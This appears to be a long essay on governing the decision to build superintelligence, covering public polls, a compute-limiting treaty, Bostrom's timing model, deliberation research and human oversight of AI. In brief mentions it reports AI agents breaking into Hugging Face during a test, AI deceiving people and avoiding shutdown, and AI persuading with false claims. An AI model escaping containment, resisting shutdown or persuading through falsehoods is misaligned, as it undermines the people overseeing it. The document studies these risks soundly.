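Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the poll that accompanied the Statement. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as AI that would greatly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also said that many researchers thought such AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

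After reading this, 64 per cent opposed developing it under current conditions. This included 30 per cent who said nobody should ever develop it and about 34 per cent who would allow it once someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16 per cent supported development, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in the launch announcement that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. In the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 5 per cent of respondents chose "as quickly as possible", and he seems to have subtracted that figure from 100. The remaining 95 per cent include those who were content with normal business development and those who were unsure.

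The poll also found that 72 per cent of people who scored high on knowledge of AI were opposed, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored low. The scoring probably explains part of this difference, because people earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who believes those things has more reason to worry.

Later polls covered different policies, so their results are hard to compare. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a survey about a bill that would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and ban superintelligence permanently. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports a survey for Politico in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Respondents had to choose between a pause and continued work that might bring great benefits.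 Verasight's earlier survey, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), covered a pause until stronger regulations were in place.

| Survey | People | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | Temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks | 67% | 16% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Pause advanced AI, ban superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
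| Public First, September 2026 | Over 2,000 in each of six countries | Pause work on more powerful AI | 45–51% | 31–40% |

Support for a pause was lowest when the question set it directly against the benefits of continuing, but a pause was still the more popular choice in all six countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that in October, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority.

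These results show that strong public buy-in does not exist now. They are much less useful for judging when it has been reached, because the answers change with the wording and respondents did not have to weigh evidence or live with the consequences of a pause. The Statement also does not say which public has to agree. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, and a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger everyone else too.

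### Why each condition needs the other

The public can agree to something because it has been misled. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled colleagues saying they needed to "sell the public" on human-level AI or people would be angry and stop it. Consent a company won through advertising, or with the help of a persuasive AI system, would show up in polls but would not mean much. People need an honest account of the risk before they can accept it, so the scientific work has to come first.

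If scientists agree that a superintelligence can be controlled, but the public hasn't consented to building it, the problem is that it would obey whoever controls it. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present course, this would be between one and ten people, with little public oversight. Solving the technical problem could therefore make public consent more important, because the remaining danger would come from those people.

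In the poll that accompanied the Statement, Americans preferred that international scientific organisations and national regulators make the decisions. Many people seem willing to delegate the technical judgement, as Östhammar's councillors did with nuclear waste. Those councillors could still say no after hearing the regulator's opinion, and nobody has designed an equivalent vote for superintelligence.

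A reader of Mowshowitz's article asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions. Probably none has on a world scale, and approval for printing or cars would have taken a very long time. But early cars could not have killed everyone, and people could ban or redesign them later. The objection would be stronger if supporters wanted the same conditions for ordinary AI tools.

### A treaty to enforce the prohibition

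Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. They propose a treaty led by the United States and China, which other countries would join. It would limit the computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single calculations. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so training another model on that scale would be illegal. People could keep using existing models.

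Governments would trace AI chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The treaty also restricts research, because better methods would undermine a fixed limit. The computing needed to reach a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what once took

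3⁵ × 10²⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to the Statement, arguing that a worldwide prohibition would need a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. Tegmark answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a short statement, but it does not show that a treaty would work. Ball pointed out that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse their system for tracking chips and researchers, but argue that a few people in control of a superintelligence would threaten freedom more.

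Rivalry is the harder problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps two years. A country that suspected a secret project elsewhere might leave the treaty and race. Public opinion could also push leaders to race. In the survey for Politico, almost half of Trump's voters said the United States must not fall behind in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

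The treaty's suggested conditions for ending the halt include an established consensus on alignment methods and years of successful research, but not public consent. A council that initially includes only the United States and China would govern the agreement, so billions of people would have no more say in ending the halt than they now have in the AI race.

### Bostrom's count of the deaths from delay

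The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made these dangers widely known, now argues that long delays also do terrible harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day and that an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if nobody aged. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

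(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Let *P* be the current risk and *r* the rate at which research lowers it. A year of waiting saves *rP*. It costs *m*₀(1 − *P*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate, because some people die before a launch that would have saved them. Everyone else gains an ordinary year, worth *m*₁ = 1/1,400 of a long life. The best moment to launch is when the gains and losses balance, at

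*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, then under the formula, launch should come when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 19 per cent. A fall from 50 per cent to that level takes about nine years.

The model's death rate of 2.5 per cent a year is too high for the near future, since 170,000 deaths a day come to about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. With the actual rate, the formula implies waiting until the risk falls to about 6 per cent. Counting future generations has a much larger effect. If extinction also destroyed a thousand times as much value in the lives of people not yet born, the risk would have to fall below about one in 4,000.

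Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks that choice and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who is apparently Bostrom writes that he does not endorse its viewpoint overall and sees it as one part of a wider moral view.

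The model also implies that older people should want superintelligence sooner, since they have less time to wait. But in Bryson Gillette's poll, opponents were older than average and supporters were younger. Older people may misjudge their own interests, or they may care about their grandchildren and the world they leave behind.

Bostrom advises moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full use, because researchers learn most from studying the actual system. This is a good plan if they can contain the system while they study it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which suggests that the dangerous period may begin before anyone decides to launch. Bostrom also warns that pauses can backfire, for example by driving work into secret military projects or by becoming a permanent ban.

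### Could an aligned system make the choice?

Some people hope that aligning a superintelligence would settle who should make irreversible decisions. They reason that it would pursue what people want with far more knowledge of the consequences, so its choices should be better than theirs, even by their own standards, and asking voters would only add mistakes.

But alignment is always alignment with somebody. A system that does exactly what its developer intends gives the developer's wishes enormous force. Aligning it with humanity is harder, because humanity may have no single preference. Suppose three equal groups rank the options for superintelligence as follows:

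| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | Build now | Build later | Never build |
| Cautious supporters | Build later | Never build | Build now |
| Opponents who fear a rival will build it later | Never build | Build now | Build later |

Of three groups, two prefer building now to building later, two prefer building later to never building, and two prefer never building to building now. Whatever the system chooses, a majority would prefer another option. More intelligence does not remove this cycle. Someone has to choose a rule for combining the preferences, which is a political decision.

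The system would also need a way to choose between people's present wishes and the wishes they would have after careful thought. Present wishes are often confused or cruel. A superintelligence that served the wishes of most European governments in 1750 would have protected slavery. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This could correct old errors, but the result may depend on how the system models people's improvement, and nobody could check it against what actual people say.

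If the system acts on the wrong values, its success could make them permanent. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this value lock-in, where one set of values prevails for an extremely long time. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a slow version, in which AI systems that allocate public resources keep following the values people originally specified.

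Even a system that knows every relevant fact has a reason to delay an irreversible decision if it is unsure which moral view is right. Quasi-option value, the value of keeping options open while learning more, applies to moral uncertainty as well as factual uncertainty. But no experiment settles a moral question, and waiting has this value only if people learn something in the meantime.

### The long reflection

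MacAskill and Toby Ord, another philosopher who worked at Oxford, have proposed the long reflection, a period for that kind of learning. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity first bring the risk of destroying itself down to a low level and keep it there. People would then debate what kind of future is best before taking irreversible steps, such as remaking human nature or settling distant galaxies under one set of values. This might take centuries or longer, but ordinary life would continue. Since the future could last for billions of years, Ord thinks humanity would lose very little by waiting centuries.

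The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in a 2021 blog post. He argued that millions of small choices about technology, work and family add up within decades to changes that would be impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries, he said, would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. He also warned that people who grew up in such a static world might come to like it, and that a small group could make the reflection last forever if ending it required broad agreement.

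Supporters can reply that the long reflection need only forbid a few enormous steps, much as the proposed moratorium on mirror life would leave most of biology unrestricted. MacAskill conceded in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that a complete long reflection is unlikely. He suggested aiming for a world that keeps its options open, with many political experiments and free debate. He acknowledged that, paradoxically, people would have to lock in some institutions, such as protections for free speech, to stop anyone from locking in everything else.

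The narrower version answers much of Hanson's criticism, but it gives up part of the original aim. Culture would keep changing while people reflected, possibly for reasons unrelated to good arguments. Someone would still have to enforce the few prohibitions everywhere. Bostrom's count of deaths is a weaker objection than it first appears, because the reflection Ord proposes could come after safe AI and the medicine it might bring.

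### Advice, refusal and reserved decisions

A more modest proposal is to use AI as an adviser and leave the decisions to people, who would then need some way to judge advice on questions they do not fully understand. Some advice is easy to check even when it was hard to find. For example, anyone with a calculator can multiply two large numbers to confirm that they are factors of a third. But nobody can quickly check a claim that a constitution will still work well in 500 years, and an adviser's good record on short-term questions is weak evidence for such a claim. Researchers have proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which helps only if exposing a false argument is easier than making it persuasive.

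A human decision-maker who approves whatever the system recommends adds nothing. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of them harmful. Reviewers who understand the proposals refuse 80 per cent of the harmful ones and 5 per cent of the good ones, so only 2 harmful proposals get through. Reviewers who cannot tell harmful proposals from good ones, and refuse 5 per cent of each, let through 9 or 10 harmful ones. About 1 per cent of the proposals they approve are harmful, the same share as without review.

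Sahoo argues that institutions drift towards this second kind of review. Human judgement looks slow and expensive, so managers use it less, and officials gradually lose the skill and standing to disagree. He proposes that some important decisions must involve real human deliberation, with AI only supplying information and pointing out implications. His simulations put the loss of human capacity decades away, but those dates are based on assumptions rather than observed institutions. The recommendation does not depend on the dates, since people get worse at tasks they stop doing.

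Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, would keep three powers away from AI systems: making irreversible decisions, directly controlling critical resources such as weapons or power grids, and expanding their own abilities without outside approval. They note that small risks add up when a system acts often. If each of a million actions had an independent one in a million chance of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss would be

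1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 63 per cent.

Shu and Wei present a theorem that these limits keep people in control even if no one can prove the AI is always right. The theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion, because a system with no authority over the most important decisions obviously cannot dominate them. The limits are still sensible, but it is hard in practice to know which decisions belong on the list, since leaded petrol looked in 1925 like a product that anyone could withdraw.

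An institution that is meant to refuse also needs time, its own experts and a safe default for when it does. These requirements are manageable for decisions about settling another planet or changing the human genome, but much harder to meet during a military attack, when waiting may itself do irreversible harm. A country that insists on human review will also act more slowly than a rival that does not, so governments might keep these powers under human control only if they can verify that their rivals do the same.

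## How well groups deliberate and people oversee machines

Leaded petrol, Hells Canyon and mirror life are well known because something went wrong or because people fought over them, so they can't show how often deliberation works. Cambridge's lay board and South Australia's citizens' jury both gave sensible reasons, but these two cases can't show what a typical board or jury would do, or what the same people would have thought if they had never met. Experiments can address this by comparing people who deliberate with people who don't, but most use much easier questions.

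### The jury theorem and shared errors

The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority can be far more reliable than its members. His theorem covers a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If eleven people judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that at least six of them are right is

sum over *k* from 6 to 11 of (11 choose *k*) × 0.6<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.4<sup>11−*k*</sup> ≈ 75 per cent.

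If people judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 people is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each person is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25 per cent of the time, and adding people lowers that figure.

The gain depends on the members making different mistakes. If all eleven simply trust the same consultant, the group is right whenever the consultant is, and ten of them add nothing. A weaker shared influence still does a lot of damage. Suppose that all eleven read the same background paper. On 70 per cent of questions it is sound, and each reader has a 75 per cent chance of being right. On the rest it is misleading, and the chance falls to 25 per cent. Each member is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the majority is right only

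(0.7 × 0.966) + (0.3 × 0.034) ≈ 69 per cent

of the time. Even a million members could not get above 70 per cent, because most of them would be wrong whenever the paper was. A panel of physicists who all learned the same theory has this problem.

Discussion can also make people's errors more alike. Suppose eleven people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, and talking until they all agree raises their shared chance to 70 per cent. They would still do worse than if they had voted separately and gone with the majority. Discussion improves accuracy only if people learn enough from it to make up for the independence they lose.

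Group members often fail to tell each other what only one of them knows. In "hidden profile" experiments, researchers give some facts to everyone and others to only one member, so that the group can find the best option only by pooling what they know. Members tend to discuss the facts they already share. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies in 2012 and found that these groups were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the facts. This is discouraging for decisions about technology, where only one engineer may know about a flaw.

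The theorem also assumes there is a correct answer. It could apply to a vote on whether a copper canister will leak, but not to a vote on whether a town should accept the risk.

### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll measures what a random sample of the public thinks before and after it studies and discusses an issue. James Fishkin of Stanford University developed the method. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, a large American deliberative poll for which 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. An advisory committee with a range of political views had checked their briefing papers for balance.

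The voters rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 in questionnaires before and after the weekend. Their answers were confidential and they never took a vote, which reduced the pressure to go along with the group. A control group of 844 people who did not attend answered the same questions.

Some opinions changed a great deal. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent. Their support for DACA, a programme that protects people who came to the country illegally as children, rose from 36 to 61 per cent. Democrats' support for the most ambitious proposals to redistribute wealth fell by as much as 40 points. Of the 26 proposals that had divided the parties most sharply, 20 divided them significantly less afterwards, while the control group's opinions hardly changed.

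Discussion seems to have been essential. When researchers tested the parts of earlier deliberative polls separately, people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all. The mix of people matters too. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie held discussions among residents of Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and separately among residents of conservative Colorado Springs. Boulder's groups became more liberal and Colorado Springs' groups more conservative. A safety panel whose members all want the experiment to go ahead could become more confident in the same way, without learning anything new.

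Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed the Dallas voters for more than a year. They combined the answers on the 26 most divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before the weekend | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
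| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All five issues | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the change had disappeared, and the rest was no longer distinguishable from changes in the control group. Other effects lasted longer. After ten months, the participants were following the election campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. They also knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress, although they had shown no such gain right after the weekend.

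The most surprising difference between the participants and the control group was in how they planned to vote. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among the participants and by about 4 in the control group. The weekend probably did not cause all of this gap, because the participants were better educated from the start and their average policy score was already 0.33 points more liberal. The weekend moved their score by less than that, 0.27 points. Fishkin and colleagues tried to allow for these differences by predicting each person's vote from earlier answers, and participants with moderate views still favoured Biden more than predicted. But this method can correct only for characteristics the researchers measured.

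A government that wants a panel's advice on a tax proposal may reasonably not mind if opinions drift back later, since it asked for people's views while the arguments were fresh. This reasoning is weaker when the government wants consent to a nuclear waste repository, which people are supposed to go on accepting for decades.

The polls also cannot show that people's new opinions were better than their old ones. The experiment measured only how far opinions moved, and there is no set of known correct answers on immigration policy to compare them with.

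### Experts and superforecasters

Questions about a technology's danger have answers, even if they become known late, so well-informed people might be expected to converge as they exchange evidence. The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this between June and October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together experts on existential risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

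The 169 participants first made forecasts alone and then worked in teams, where they read and criticised each other's reasoning. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to see who was right about extinction, they offered prizes for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would forecast.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that two groups of forecasters barely moved towards each other after months of argument and millions of words. The experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the other group put it at 0.4 per cent. Yet the people most and least worried about AI mostly agreed about what would happen over the next few years, so early events could do little to settle the argument.

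Even the outcome in 2100 will probably not settle it. If someone thinks today that either estimate is equally likely to be correct, and humanity then survives, the chance that the higher one was correct falls from 50 per cent only to

0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 0.996) ≈ 49.3 per cent.

Some of the short-range forecasts can now be checked. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI systems about a 2 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave them about 9 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups badly underestimated the pace of progress, which is a reason to distrust their long-range forecasts, but it does not show how dangerous the technology is.

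The institute later had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss their differences for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The participants did learn more about why they disagreed. A board's experts may therefore never agree about such a risk, and the board will have to decide how to act while they disagree.

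### People who check a machine's answers

Researchers have tested human review of machines much more often than deliberation about technology, partly because the experiments are easy to score. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

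People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people made its results worse. Combinations also did badly on decisions and well on creating content such as text. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall loss or gain.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for newer experiments with generative AI, read them and extracted the numbers. Across results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). If results follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.35 puts the average combination at the 36th percentile of the better performer's results.

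The second figure is less certain, because only 54 experiments had also tested the AI alone. Leaving out 8 unusual ones reduced the loss to −0.20. The benchmark may also be slightly too high, since choosing the better of two measured scores tends to select one raised by chance. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, which they describe as a sanity check.

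A calculation with invented but plausible figures shows how people can gain from a machine and still make its results worse. Say that a radiologist working alone reads 80 per cent of scans correctly and a program reads 95 per cent correctly. If the radiologist accepts 97 per cent of the program's correct readings and corrects 30 per cent of its wrong ones, the two together are right on

(0.95 × 0.97) + (0.05 × 0.30) ≈ 93.7 per cent

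of scans. This is much better than the radiologist and slightly worse than the program.

The figure of 30 per cent is not unusually pessimistic. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave radiologists deliberately wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent, with the most experienced doing best. Trusting a machine too much is called automation bias. In another experiment, recruiters with a very good AI system read job applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one, so improving a system can make people worse at reviewing its output. People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice.

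Results from ordinary practice can look much better. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2 per cent of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. That comes to about 570 correct overrides and 70 mistaken ones. But these figures leave out the wrong AI readings that radiologists accepted, which are the errors that automation bias produces.

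Average accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a review is worth having. In the calculation, the radiologist corrects 1.5 scans in every hundred and introduces errors into about 2.9. The review still does more good than harm if the errors it removes are more than about twice as bad as the ones it adds. A reviewer who often stops harmless actions may be worth having if the harmful actions they also stop would be irreversible.

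### Laws that put a person in charge

Many governments rely on human review of algorithms. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee and override them, although this requirement does not apply yet. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that such rules have two flaws. First, most of the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors and biases. Second, the assumption that they can gives officials a false sense of security when adopting algorithms and reduces the blame on the people who sell and choose them when something goes wrong.

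The blame may fall on the reviewer instead. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was watching a television show. Uber reached a settlement with the family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver had been careless, but people are bad at the job Uber had given her, watching a machine that almost always works and reacting within seconds when it doesn't.

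Htin would make companies redesign the job. For example, a judge could have to write down a view of the case before seeing an algorithm's risk score. This restores some of the independence that Condorcet's theorem assumes, since the judge's errors no longer follow the machine's. It also takes more time, and many organisations bought the machine to save time.

Michael Santoro, in an opinion article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, makes a similar case about weapons. He thinks a soldier with seconds to decide whether a white van carries a bomb is the least reliable safeguard against a targeting system's mistakes. He argues that commanders should decide beforehand how much risk to civilians is acceptable, and that operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing. He is probably right about the time pressure, but he offers no data and assumes that the soldier knows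 nothing the system does not. Moving the judgement into the design also means that one flaw can repeat the same mistake many times, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary.

Green and Santoro would both rely less on the person who approves each output and more on people who decide whether and how to use the machine. Green wants public agencies to justify an algorithm, with evidence that any planned human review works, and then get democratic approval before adopting it. The poor results in experiments on human review provide little evidence about how well people would make such decisions. A radiologist has a few minutes with one scan and already knows the machine's answer, while a legislature has months, can commission its own tests and can hear from people who want to reject the machine altogether. The successful weekend in Dallas likewise doesn't suggest that its participants could check a thousand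 outputs a day.

The two kinds of decision share one weakness. A council that receives a single confident report from a regulator is in much the same position as a radiologist who sees the machine's answer before forming their own judgment.

### AI as persuader and mediator

Deliberating bodies may increasingly get their arguments from AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive AI is in nearly 19,000 conversations. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

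| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, had helped choose the policies and could win prizes of up to £1,000. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers from a fundraising firm raised donations by about 7 pence per person, and AI by about 21 pence.

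AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much it writes. It sent messages of almost 300 words within a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

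Opinions mostly drifted back, as they had after the weekend in Dallas. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This offers some reassurance about public opinion in general, but very little about irreversible decisions, because a temporary change in opinion can still affect a vote.

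A citizens' panel could limit AI witnesses' answers to the length and speed a human could manage, which would remove the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The panel would still need someone to check the claims. The experiments used paid volunteers who talked alone with a stranger, and the effect may be smaller in a group where other members can object.

AI can also help people agree. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and his colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published tests of an AI mediator with small groups in Britain. Members wrote down their views on a political question, and the system drafted a joint statement and revised it after they criticised it. Members preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the test does not show that the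 system could replace a professional. In an earlier experiment, Lisa Argyle and her colleagues had AI suggest more considerate wording to Americans who were arguing online about gun control. The conversations improved, but people's views on gun policy did not change.

Neither experiment tested whether AI made a group's conclusions more accurate. An AI mediator may find common ground by leaving out an awkward fact that only one member knows, which is how groups fail in the hidden profile experiments. If panels in many countries used the same mediator, they could all make the same mistake.

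### Judgement that nobody can score

None of these studies tests judgement on a rare, irreversible choice whose outcome stays unknown for decades. Researchers who study human review need to know the right answer soon after the experiment, so they choose tasks such as reading scans. Deliberative polls cover harder questions, but nobody can score the answers. The forecasting tournament came closest because its subject was catastrophe, but its participants estimated risks without having to decide anything or live with the result.

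It would be nearly impossible to test directly whether careful deliberation improves these decisions. Suppose groups choose rightly 75 per cent of the time with careful deliberation and 60 per cent without it, the same gap as between Condorcet's eleven voters and one of them alone. Researchers would need about 150 decisions of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. They would also have to assign the method of deciding at random and follow each decision for decades. Few governments would agree to random assignment for decisions about nuclear waste or frontier AI models.

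Researchers could approximate a real test of group deliberation by using past decisions, such as the one on leaded petrol. They could disguise the names, give some groups only the evidence available at the time, and compare their choices with those of people who read the same evidence alone. But the researchers would already know the outcome when they chose the evidence, and the participants would have no jobs, profits or neighbours at stake.
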